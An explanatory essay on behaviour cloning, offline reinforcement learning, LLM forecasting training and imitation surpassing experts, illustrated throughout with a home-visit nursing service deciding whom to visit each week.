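Two common practices in robotics can keep small mistakes from growing. One is to collect more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert can stabilise the system. In the simplified example, a few demonstrations that started slightly off the path would reveal the sign of ξ.

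Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* how to get this variety by adding small random disturbances while the expert acts. The disturbances push the system off course, so the data includes the expert's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require repeated rounds of questions to the expert. It worked about as well as more elaborate methods that use such rounds on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and was more reliable on a simulated humanoid. This was partly because the other methods collect data with half-trained policies, which performed so badly on the humanoid that their data was less useful.

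The other practice is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. The robot therefore acts briefly without feedback. In the worst-case examples, feedback makes the errors grow because the policy reacts wrongly to its own small deviations. If the system is stable by itself, a long enough chunk gives those deviations time to fade, and Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking then prevents exponential error growth. Many robots meet this condition because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to the position the policy commands. Where the system is unstable without control, chunking isn't enough and the demonstrations have to change.

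Two papers from August 2026 question whether this is the main reason that chunking works in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that what a demonstrator saw ten steps earlier predicted the current action better than the current view did, perhaps because people take time to react. They then built policies that chose a single action at each step from an old observation. These policies matched or beat chunking without committing to a sequence of actions.

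Lazzati and colleagues still found that chunking reduced compounding error, but relying on an older observation often reduced it enough without chunking. On some tasks, chunking also helped because a policy that learns to predict actions at many different delays behaves like a group of models whose errors partly cancel out. When the researchers chose the delay at random at each step instead of chunking, the policy performed just as well.

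Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, give more importance to the expert's memory. Most robot policies receive only the latest one or two images, while a human demonstrator remembers what happened earlier and may know things that the cameras miss. The researchers trained the same kind of policy on two sets of automated experts. The best policies generally took a new observation after every action when the experts' actions depended only on the current state, but executing several actions before observing again helped when the experts also used the past. On a furniture-assembly task, training with a form of DAgger aimed at reducing compounding error changed the best number of actions between observations much less than changing the expert did. Once the policy had a long enough history, executing several actions at a time no longer helped.

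Zhang and colleagues had reported a case where chunking helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this came from a small training set, or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time and whose failures were left out of the data. Their findings don't contradict the stability theorem, which shows that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially but not that robots in general need it to do so. The findings do suggest that part of what looked like compounding error was a mismatch between what the expert knew and what the clone could see, much as Song and colleagues found.

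### Slow institutional decisions

None of these researchers studied an institution, so applying their results to the home-visit service is an inference. The exponential theorem does not directly apply there, because each patient is either on the list or not. The horizon is also short, at 26 weekly decisions. With ε = 0.01, the quadratic bound is about 6.8 out of a possible 26, and the bound for recoverable mistakes with u = 3 is about 0.8.

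Those figures are too optimistic because they treat the whole list as one action. If a clone fills each of the 40 places as the nurse would 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reproduce the full list in only 67% of weeks. That makes ε 0.33 and raises the quadratic bound to more than 200, which is useless when the most that can be lost is 26. But swapping two patients with similar needs would do almost no harm, so the harm from a typical swap matters more than how often the clone's list differs from the nurse's.

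Many such mistakes can be corrected. A patient whose dressing is a week late can go on the next list, and most of the file depends on the illness rather than on last week's visits, as in the handwriting test. But a man with heart failure who goes unseen for seven weeks may be in hospital or dead before a later list can help him. Since u varies so much between patients, the service could let the clone handle cases where delay does little harm and still require the nurse's approval for the rest.

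Missing information may be a bigger problem than the length of the task. The nurse heard the widower's flat voice on the phone and the clone did not, so the clone is misspecified however many Mondays it trains on. A longer history might reveal his low mood through missed appointments or repeated calls if it lasts for months, but not if it comes and goes within a week. In that case, recording the nurse's reasons for each choice could help more than collecting another year of lists. Planning a month of visits at once, the equivalent of action chunking, would be a poor substitute because it would ignore anything the service learned during that month.

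The service also needs records of what to do after something has gone wrong. Having the nurse correct each of the clone's lists before anyone acts on it would protect patients, but the records would still cover only situations that the nurse's choices produce, so the clone would never see how the nurse deals with a patient whom the clone has neglected. Snow, staff sickness and holiday cover sometimes disrupt the lists already, and the nurse's decisions in the following weeks show how to recover. Those weeks could be among the most useful examples in the file, though an engineer cleaning the data might remove them as unusual.

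## How much data does each method need when outcomes are slow and noisy?

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a new policy gives 52% of patients a good outcome, compared with 50% under the old one. It assigns patients to the two policies at random and compares the results. The standard formula for the number of patients it needs under each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

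where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the policies are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 50% and 52%, n is about 9,800, or 19,600 patients in all. Detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many, because the formula squares the gap.

Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer patients. If a new policy cut hospital readmissions from 20% to 15%, a study would need about 900 patients per policy to show it. A home-visit service with 300 patients at a time, each staying for 60 days, sees about 1,800 people a year, so it could detect that effect in a year. Detecting the two-point difference would take nearly 11 years. These figures assume that one patient's result doesn't depend on another's, which is doubtful when patients compete for the same 40 visits.

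Delay is a separate problem. If the outcome takes a year to appear, every comparison takes at least a year, however many patients take part. Ten rounds of improvement, each building on the last, would take at least a decade.

### One result for many decisions

A reinforcement learner makes small adjustments after each batch of results, without testing each change for statistical significance, and relies on the errors to cancel out over time. Noise still limits how fast it learns, especially when a result arrives only after many decisions and the learner has to work out which of them deserve credit or blame. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

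Suppose the service gets one score at the end of a 26-week run. Each week adds a random amount to that score, with variance σ², independently of the other weeks. To learn whether a different choice in week three would add d to the score, the learner must detect d against the variation from all H weeks. The number of runs it needs is roughly proportional to

Hσ² / d².

With only a final score, the learner needs about 26 times as many runs as it would with a separate score for each week, and each run takes half a year.

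Demonstrations avoid this problem because their labels are available before the outcomes are known. Each Monday list labels 300 patients as "visit" or "no visit", which gives 7,800 labels in half a year. These carry less information than 7,800 independent examples, because a patient's file changes little from week to week. They also record only what the nurse did, which may not be what worked.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the reward still to come from each state so that they can evaluate a decision before the final result, based on whether it led to a more promising state. However, they train each estimate partly on the estimate for the next step, so errors in later estimates spread to earlier ones.

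*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows that delaying rewards can hurt one learning method much more than another. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues took fixed records of simulated walking robots and moved all of each run's reward to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. The average score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from step-by-step estimates, fell from 84 to 41. The score of Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from the total reward that followed them, barely changed.

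More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained several algorithms on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods, which included cloning, solved all four long tasks, and all of the methods failed completely at the hardest task. Using models up to 35 times larger didn't fix this. In a simpler test, the learner had to memorise a long sequence of correct choices, and any mistake sent it back to the start. An algorithm that updated its estimates over 64 steps at a time coped better with longer sequences than one that updated them one step at a time, because errors had fewer chances to build up.

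Shortening the horizon therefore helps, but it can also discard information needed to tell policies apart. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, shows that training on short segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from worse ones, even with unlimited data. If the health service scored each list by readmissions in the following two weeks, it would get results sooner but miss benefits that take years to show.

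### Learning from old records

Offline RL learns from a fixed record of past decisions and rewards, so it avoids experimenting on patients. But as Murphy points out, the learner can't know what would have happened after actions that nobody took. Conservative algorithms such as CQL therefore give low value estimates to actions that are rare in the records.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two methods on equal amounts of data. They assumed that the total reward in any run is at most 1, as when a robot either succeeds or fails at a task. Leaving out constant factors, the expected gap between the learned policy and the best possible policy is at most

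cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|Hι/N

offline RL: √(C*|S|Hι/N) + C*|S|Hι/N.

N is the number of recorded decisions, |S| is the number of possible states, and H is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. ι stands for factors that grow only slowly with the size of the problem. C* measures how well the records cover the best policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in some state to how often that combination appears in the records. If the records come from the best policy, C* is 1.

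The first term for cloning doesn't contain N, so no amount of data makes up for an imperfect expert. Both terms for offline RL shrink as N grows. Suppose |S|Hι/N is 0.01 and H is 26. With a perfect expert (C* = 1), the bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. If C* is 1.02, the bound rises to 0.27 for cloning but stays at about 0.11 for offline RL. With 100 times as much data, the bound would still be 0.26 for cloning but would fall to 0.01 for offline RL.

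These are upper limits, so a method with a lower one won't necessarily do better in practice. The analysis also assumes that the clone acts at random in any state missing from the records, whereas a neural network can often generalise from similar states. Still, Kumar and colleagues prove that when C* is exactly 1, no offline method can improve much on cloning in the worst case, so offline RL needs some extra structure in the problem or data to do much better.

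One such advantage arises when a task has few critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot can cross an open room by many routes but must steer carefully through a narrow doorway. The learner can use rewards to learn that most choices in the open room are fine, while a clone is trained to copy every step. Kumar and colleagues prove that a form of offline RL can match or beat cloning when a run contains about one critical state on average and the records cover every state and action well enough. Home visiting may have this structure, since the harm from a late visit varies so much between patients.

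Offline RL can also benefit from noisy data, which shows what happens off the expert's usual path. If the records still cover the important states, the bound for offline RL grows with √H, while the one for cloning grows with H. In a simulated task of opening a drawer and grasping an object, a clone of an expert succeeded 33% of the time, while CQL trained on the same amount of noisy data succeeded 92% of the time. On a longer task, the clone succeeded 15% of the time and CQL 86%.

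CQL beat cloning on expert data only after careful tuning. On that first task, tuning raised its success rate from 23%, which was below cloning's, to 52%. On four tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL and cloning performed about equally well.

### Later tests of offline RL

Later experiments were less favourable to CQL, particularly with human data. Bhargava and colleagues trained both methods on people's demonstrations of robot tasks with a reward only at the end. With demonstrations from a skilled operator, cloning succeeded 91% of the time and CQL 46%. With the least skilled operators, cloning succeeded 60% of the time and CQL 6%. So offline RL isn't necessarily the better choice when human demonstrations are imperfect. Kumar and colleagues' noisy data came from scripts and partly trained programs, whose mistakes may be more useful than people's. Differences in tuning may also explain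 part of the disagreement.

A simpler way to use rewards is to keep only the best runs and clone those. Kumar and colleagues argued that this should still do worse than offline RL on long tasks with noisy data. But Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that cloning the best runs scored 78 on the walking-robot records with late rewards, compared with 41 for CQL and 39 for ordinary cloning. They used Bhargava and colleagues' CQL settings, so the result doesn't show how well CQL could do with better tuning.

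Filtering works well in these simulations because the same actions reliably lead to the same results. In a health service, many of the best runs would just be lucky. If the service kept the half-years with the fewest emergency admissions, it might copy whatever the nurse did in mild winters.

Benchmark results can also make offline RL look better at using rewards than it is. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced the true rewards in many standard tests with zeros or a constant average and often got nearly the same performance. The algorithms stay close to the recorded actions, so good records can produce a good policy whatever the rewards are. But in factory scheduling, *Offline reinforcement learning for job-shop scheduling problems* (2024) found that adding a reward term improved on cloning alone, with training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples.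 A factory can calculate how long a schedule takes as soon as the schedule is complete, so the rewards are immediate and exact.

Offline RL and filtered cloning both need those rewards in the records. The nurse's old lists contain none. The service could link the lists to later hospital admissions, but then somebody would have to decide that admissions are what matters. It would also have to adjust for the nurse having visited the sickest patients, who go into hospital more often anyway. Offline RL avoids the danger of new trials, but it still requires someone to choose an objective and wait for results.

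### What a simulator changes

A simulator can almost eliminate the noise. With a million simulated patients under each policy, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 0.07 percentage points. But if the simulator overstates one policy's benefit by three percentage points, the worse policy may look clearly better, and simulating more patients doesn't reduce that error.

To check directly that a simulated two-point difference is real, the service would still need about 19,600 actual patients. It would need less data to check some parts of the simulator, such as how often people with heart failure get worse in a week. The effect of a visit is harder to check, because past visits weren't assigned at random. A simulator therefore saves the most data when people already understand how the parts of a system behave and only need to find a good way to act on them.

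Forecasting is unusual because the past can serve as a nearly exact simulator. Suppose a language model was trained on data up to July 2025. Researchers can show it news up to October, ask about an event in November, and grade the answer immediately because they already know what happened. The forecast has no effect on the event, so they don't need to model how the world would respond. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides a replayable environment of this kind for training and testing forecasting models.

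The main error in such a simulator is leakage, where information from the future gets into the past. A news article may have the wrong date, or the choice of questions may reveal the answer. If somebody asks in January whether a minister will resign by December, the question can close early only if the minister resigns. A dataset of questions closed by June will therefore contain too many resignations. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, guarded against this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also removed questions where another model found leaked information in the news.

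*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on questions that are still open and gives the reward once the answer is known. This removes most opportunities for leakage, but training again has to wait for outcomes.

### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting tests how well a system can learn from real but noisy outcomes. Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. Researchers usually grade a yes-or-no forecast with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

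In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two fairly small language models each write two forecasts for each of thousands of resolved questions. They then trained each model to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. Both models improved by 7–10% and roughly matched the much larger GPT-4o. Control models trained on randomly ranked pairs improved little or not at all, so most of the gain came from ranking the forecasts by outcome. The method, which the paper calls self-play, is self-play only in a loose sense because the ranking depends on real events.

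Ranking forecasts in this way can encourage overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 70% once and 90% once. The 90% forecast will be closer to the outcome 70% of the time, so the model will usually learn to prefer it. The Brier score corrects this because it also counts the size of the errors. The 90% forecast is better by 0.08 when the event happens but worse by 0.32 when it doesn't, so the 70% forecast scores better on average.

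A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has a similar flaw. It has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This removes much of the luck, since all the answers face the same outcome. But GRPO then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards, which can make a small gain count as much as a large loss. In Turtel and colleagues' tests with GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 8% were, although the model also produced some gibberish, which the researchers reduced with penalties. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the division can also distort forecasts for questions with more than two possible answers. In their experiments, it made the probabilities worse while barely changing how often the model's top choice was right.

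The table compares four of these experiments, including a later one from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used different test questions, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Experiment | Training data | Method | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, February 2025 | 9,427 questions | Ranked pairs, Phi-4 model | 0.221 to 0.200 |
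| Turtel and colleagues, May 2025 | 10,000 market questions and about 100,000 generated ones | RL, average of seven runs | 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, January 2026 | 5,120 generated questions | RL | 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasting tasks | RL, including searches for evidence | 0.731 to 0.626 |

The last row uses a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, on which spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771.

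Adding more training questions doesn't always help much. In the May 2025 experiment, training on the 10,000 market questions alone gave a score of 0.199. Adding about ten times as many generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved this only to 0.190. *Curating the Future* found that training on questions generated from news made its models worse until the researchers selected the questions carefully.

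Models learned to forecast politics and economics from only several thousand outcomes because they had already learned a great deal from human writing. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the forecasting company Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in an autumn 2025 tournament without any special training in forecasting. Mantic then trained an open model on about 10,000 questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added only three points instead of seven. These systems therefore combine imitation with learning from results, and outcomes mostly improve how they use knowledge that came from people.

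Credit assignment is harder when the model also has to find its own evidence. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a reward based only on the outcome gives little information about which searches were useful, and may teach a model to report how often such events usually happen. Two projects from October 2026 still made progress. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each event on about four different dates, which worked better than using a single date. Forecasts for the same event are all scored against one outcome, so this provides less information than four times as many events would. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 questions. Its calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often events happened, improved by 30–40%, while its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25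 per forecast.

### Learning from outcomes or from other people's forecasts

A model could also be trained to match market prices. A market price combines many people's judgements into a probability, so this is closer to imitation than to learning from results. Prices are also much less noisy than individual outcomes. Estimating a 50% chance with a standard error of five points takes 100 outcomes, while a price that is usually within about five points of the truth gives similar information immediately.

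In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) compared exact and noisy rewards on arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model received rewards based on the true answer. For the other, Levy replaced the answer with a random result of 0 or 100, using the true answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. After 512 examples, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the correct format reached about 68%, so the noisy results appear to have made learning worse. Levy then trained small models on 512 market prices, and they came closer to the market's forecasts than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

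The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of learning from outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted using GRPO with the division that distorts probabilities, and said this weakened the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues' experiments show that learning from single outcomes can work with more data and a better algorithm. Levy also judged the real-world forecasts by how closely they matched the market, and that measure can't show whether a model has become better than the market.

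Markets and other outside forecasts remain hard to beat. In the May 2025 experiment, Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, much better than the trained model's 0.190 (lower is better). The model still made a profit in simulated betting, mostly on questions where the prices implied an uncertain outcome, so its forecasts contained some information that the prices did not. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found a similar result on 4,974 questions. The best language model on its own scored 25% worse than calibrated outside forecasts, but a combination of the two scored about 3% better than the outside forecasts alone.

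Forecasting is easier to learn from than the allocation of home visits in one respect. Once an event has happened, researchers can grade every possible forecast of it, but after a home visit nobody can see what would have happened without it. The service could train a model on thousands of old files to predict who will be admitted under the nurse's current policy. But the patients at highest risk aren't necessarily the ones a visit would help most, and learning who benefits would still require comparing similar patients who did and didn't get one.

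## Can an imitator do better than the experts it copies?

Psychologists had evidence by 1970 that an imitator can do better than its expert. If the expert's mistakes are partly random, the imitator can avoid some of them without ever learning the right answers. People often assume that an imitator can at best equal its expert, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason: without a reward or some other correcting signal, "there is no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations."

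### A formula fitted to the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 11 personality test scores for each of the same 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings. This is behaviour cloning with a very simple model, fitted without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

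Goldberg then compared the psychologists' and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. This also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

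The formula's advantage is consistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same results differently on different days, and random variation of this kind can only reduce accuracy. The formula keeps the psychologist's general rule and drops the variation. It also drops any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a pair of scores that matter only in combination. Goldberg's equation sets one effect against the other:

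gain = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the formula and that best weighted sum. C measures the insight that the formula misses. It is the correlation between the part of the ratings that the formula doesn't explain and the part of the diagnoses that the best weighted sum doesn't explain. For the average psychologist, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The first term comes to 0.072 and the second to 0.045, so the psychologists had some skill that the formulas lacked, but the formulas gained more from consistency than they lost by missing that skill.

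Psychologists call this effect bootstrapping. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* and found that the formulas did better than the judges overall, but the results varied a lot. Across 39 tasks in medicine, business, education and psychology, the median gain in correlation was 0.04, and on 10 tasks the judges did better than their formulas. They found no clear evidence that the gain depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

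### What the formula takes from the expert

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes tested whether these results depend on a formula capturing an expert's particular wisdom, using formulas whose weights came from no expert. Dawes and a colleague chose only the direction of each factor, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They set the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study, or made all the weights equal. The table shows average correlations with the actual outcomes.

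| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
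| Values of shapes in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, and equal weights did better in every study. The experts' useful contribution was therefore knowing which factors matter and in which direction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the features they recorded from the slides did predict survival when combined by a formula fitted to the outcomes.

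The results for equal weights suggest a low-effort alternative to cloning for the home-visit service. The service could take the factors its nurses consider important, put them on a common scale and add them up with equal weights.

The evidence comes from outcomes that researchers could measure, such as grades and diagnoses. Dawes acknowledged this but argued that critics had already had 25 years to find a long-term outcome that people predicted better than formulas. But critics could not have found a counterexample among outcomes that nobody can measure.

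### Pooling several experts

Random mistakes also tend to cancel out when several experts judge the same case. Suppose five nurses each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a patient needs a visit, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If five nurses are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

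Most groups fall in between. Suppose 20% of patients mislead all five nurses, and each nurse independently judges 87.5% of the others correctly. Each nurse is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 79% of the time. Adding more nurses could never raise this above 80%.

In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. A formula fitted to this average was no more accurate, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The average was more accurate than the typical psychologist but less accurate than the best one, who scored 0.39. Goldberg tried to identify the best psychologist without using the diagnoses, but neither agreement with the group nor how well a formula could predict a psychologist's ratings was a reliable guide.

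### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Cloning lets a neural network combine experts' judgments, because it learns roughly what share of them would choose each action in similar situations. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network that picks actions at random in those proportions can't beat the best expert, because its expected reward is the experts' average. Always choosing the most probable action amounts to a majority vote, which can beat every expert.

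A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the network favours its top choice. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 increases the first to 0.66, and a temperature of 0.1 increases it to above 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an imitator can outplay the people it copies, using games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three models on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the written record of a game, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but at a temperature of 1 they did not surpass those players.

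The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble an erratic 2000-rated one. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study used three datasets and measured variety only in common positions. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as "just denoising of errors" and do not claim that the models found ideas beyond those of human players. The 1000 model was still likely to lose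 to Stockfish on its level 1 setting, whereas AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish at full strength through self-play.

An imitator also adds errors of its own, which can outweigh the benefit of removing the expert's. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compared a robot-hand controller with the script it had learned from. The two were equally successful at normal speed. At twice that speed, the script alone succeeded from 42 starting positions, and the imitator alone succeeded from 11. A script is already consistent, so imitation had little random error to remove.

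### Specialists and shared mistakes

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) presents a formal model with five ways imitation can beat people, the first of which is removing noise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested noise removal and two other routes, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In the first test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, so about 20 experts gave the right answer to each question while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

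In a yes-or-no decision, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If five nurses were each independently right only 40% of the time about whether to visit, their majority would be right 32% of the time.

Abreu and colleagues note that real mistakes are rarely independent, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still surpass every expert if each expert writes mostly about what they know. In the paper's second test, individual experts knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects. The home-visit service could benefit similarly if a palliative care nurse made the decisions about dying patients and a heart specialist made those about heart failure. If nurses take turns on Mondays instead, the records for each condition contain as many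 decisions from the nurse who judges it less well as from the one who judges it better.

The third route is to combine knowledge held by different experts. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where the founder was born. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining two such facts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. Every part of these answers still came from an expert, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework.

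Studies of language models also show that the benefit of using a group depends on how much its members' errors differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), copies of the best model deliberating together gave more accurate answers than a mixed group that included weaker models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the best way to weight a group's answers depended on how much the members' errors differed, so even a weak model could help. Choosing between a group and its best member therefore requires knowing something about how accurate each member is and where it goes wrong.

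Demonstrators' skill is hardest to estimate when all of them are unskilled. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) trained a model to estimate skill on a scale from 0 to 1. When skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's errors were below 0.004. When everyone's skill was between 0.05 and 0.15, its initial errors rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, about as large as the skill levels, and it tended to rate bad demonstrations too highly.

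### When experts deserve copying

Another way to judge experts is to ask whether they have had a chance to become good, because their confidence is not a reliable guide. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters and other experienced professionals, expected to disagree about expert intuition. But in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

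Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they used, including some that were missing from the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, according to Kahneman and Klein, because history is too complex to predict. Many professions fail the second. Psychotherapists, for example, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

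A person can therefore be an expert in some parts of a job and not others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that lists nurses and physicians both among those with real expertise and among those without it. The senior nurse who draws up the Monday list may be very good at recognising who will deteriorate this week, because the outcome is usually known within days, but gets little useful feedback on whether a visit will keep somebody out of a care home two years later. The service has better grounds for copying the first kind of judgement than the second, but its records contain only the final list, which combines the two.

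People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Dawes describes a milder version, in which a waiter expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets the small tip he expected. A nurse might similarly conclude that quiet patients rarely need visits, because staff hear about problems only from patients who call.

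If every nurse in the service has learned that lesson, neither consistency nor pooling will correct it. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that when judges all misunderstand a piece of information, a model of their decisions will reproduce the error. Working out the nurses' goal from their choices might not help either, since the lists would look the same if the nurses cared less about quiet patients. To discover the mistake, the service would need information from outside its records, which it could get, for instance, by visiting a random sample of patients who never call and checking how they are.

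## Can the missing objective be worked out from what experts do?

If a nurse sometimes makes mistakes, a health service might prefer to learn the nurse's goal instead of copying every decision. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal by searching for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the problem and proposed three algorithms for it.

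*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the argument that a reward often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does. "Prevent emergency admissions" is much shorter than half a year of Monday lists. It would also still apply if the service could suddenly make 60 visits a week, a situation for which a clone has no examples.

### From lists to a reward

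The engineers begin by choosing the features of a patient that might matter. Suppose the reward for a visit is

r = w₁ × risk of admission + w₂ × weeks since last visit + w₃ × recent complaints,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unknown. A program guesses the weights, uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that earns the most under them, and compares that policy's lists with the nurse's. Suppose the patients on the program's lists have an average risk of 20% and have waited six weeks, while the nurse's have an average risk of 30% and have waited four. The guess gave too little weight to risk and too much to waiting, so the program raises w₁, lowers w₂ and tries again. It stops when the averages match.

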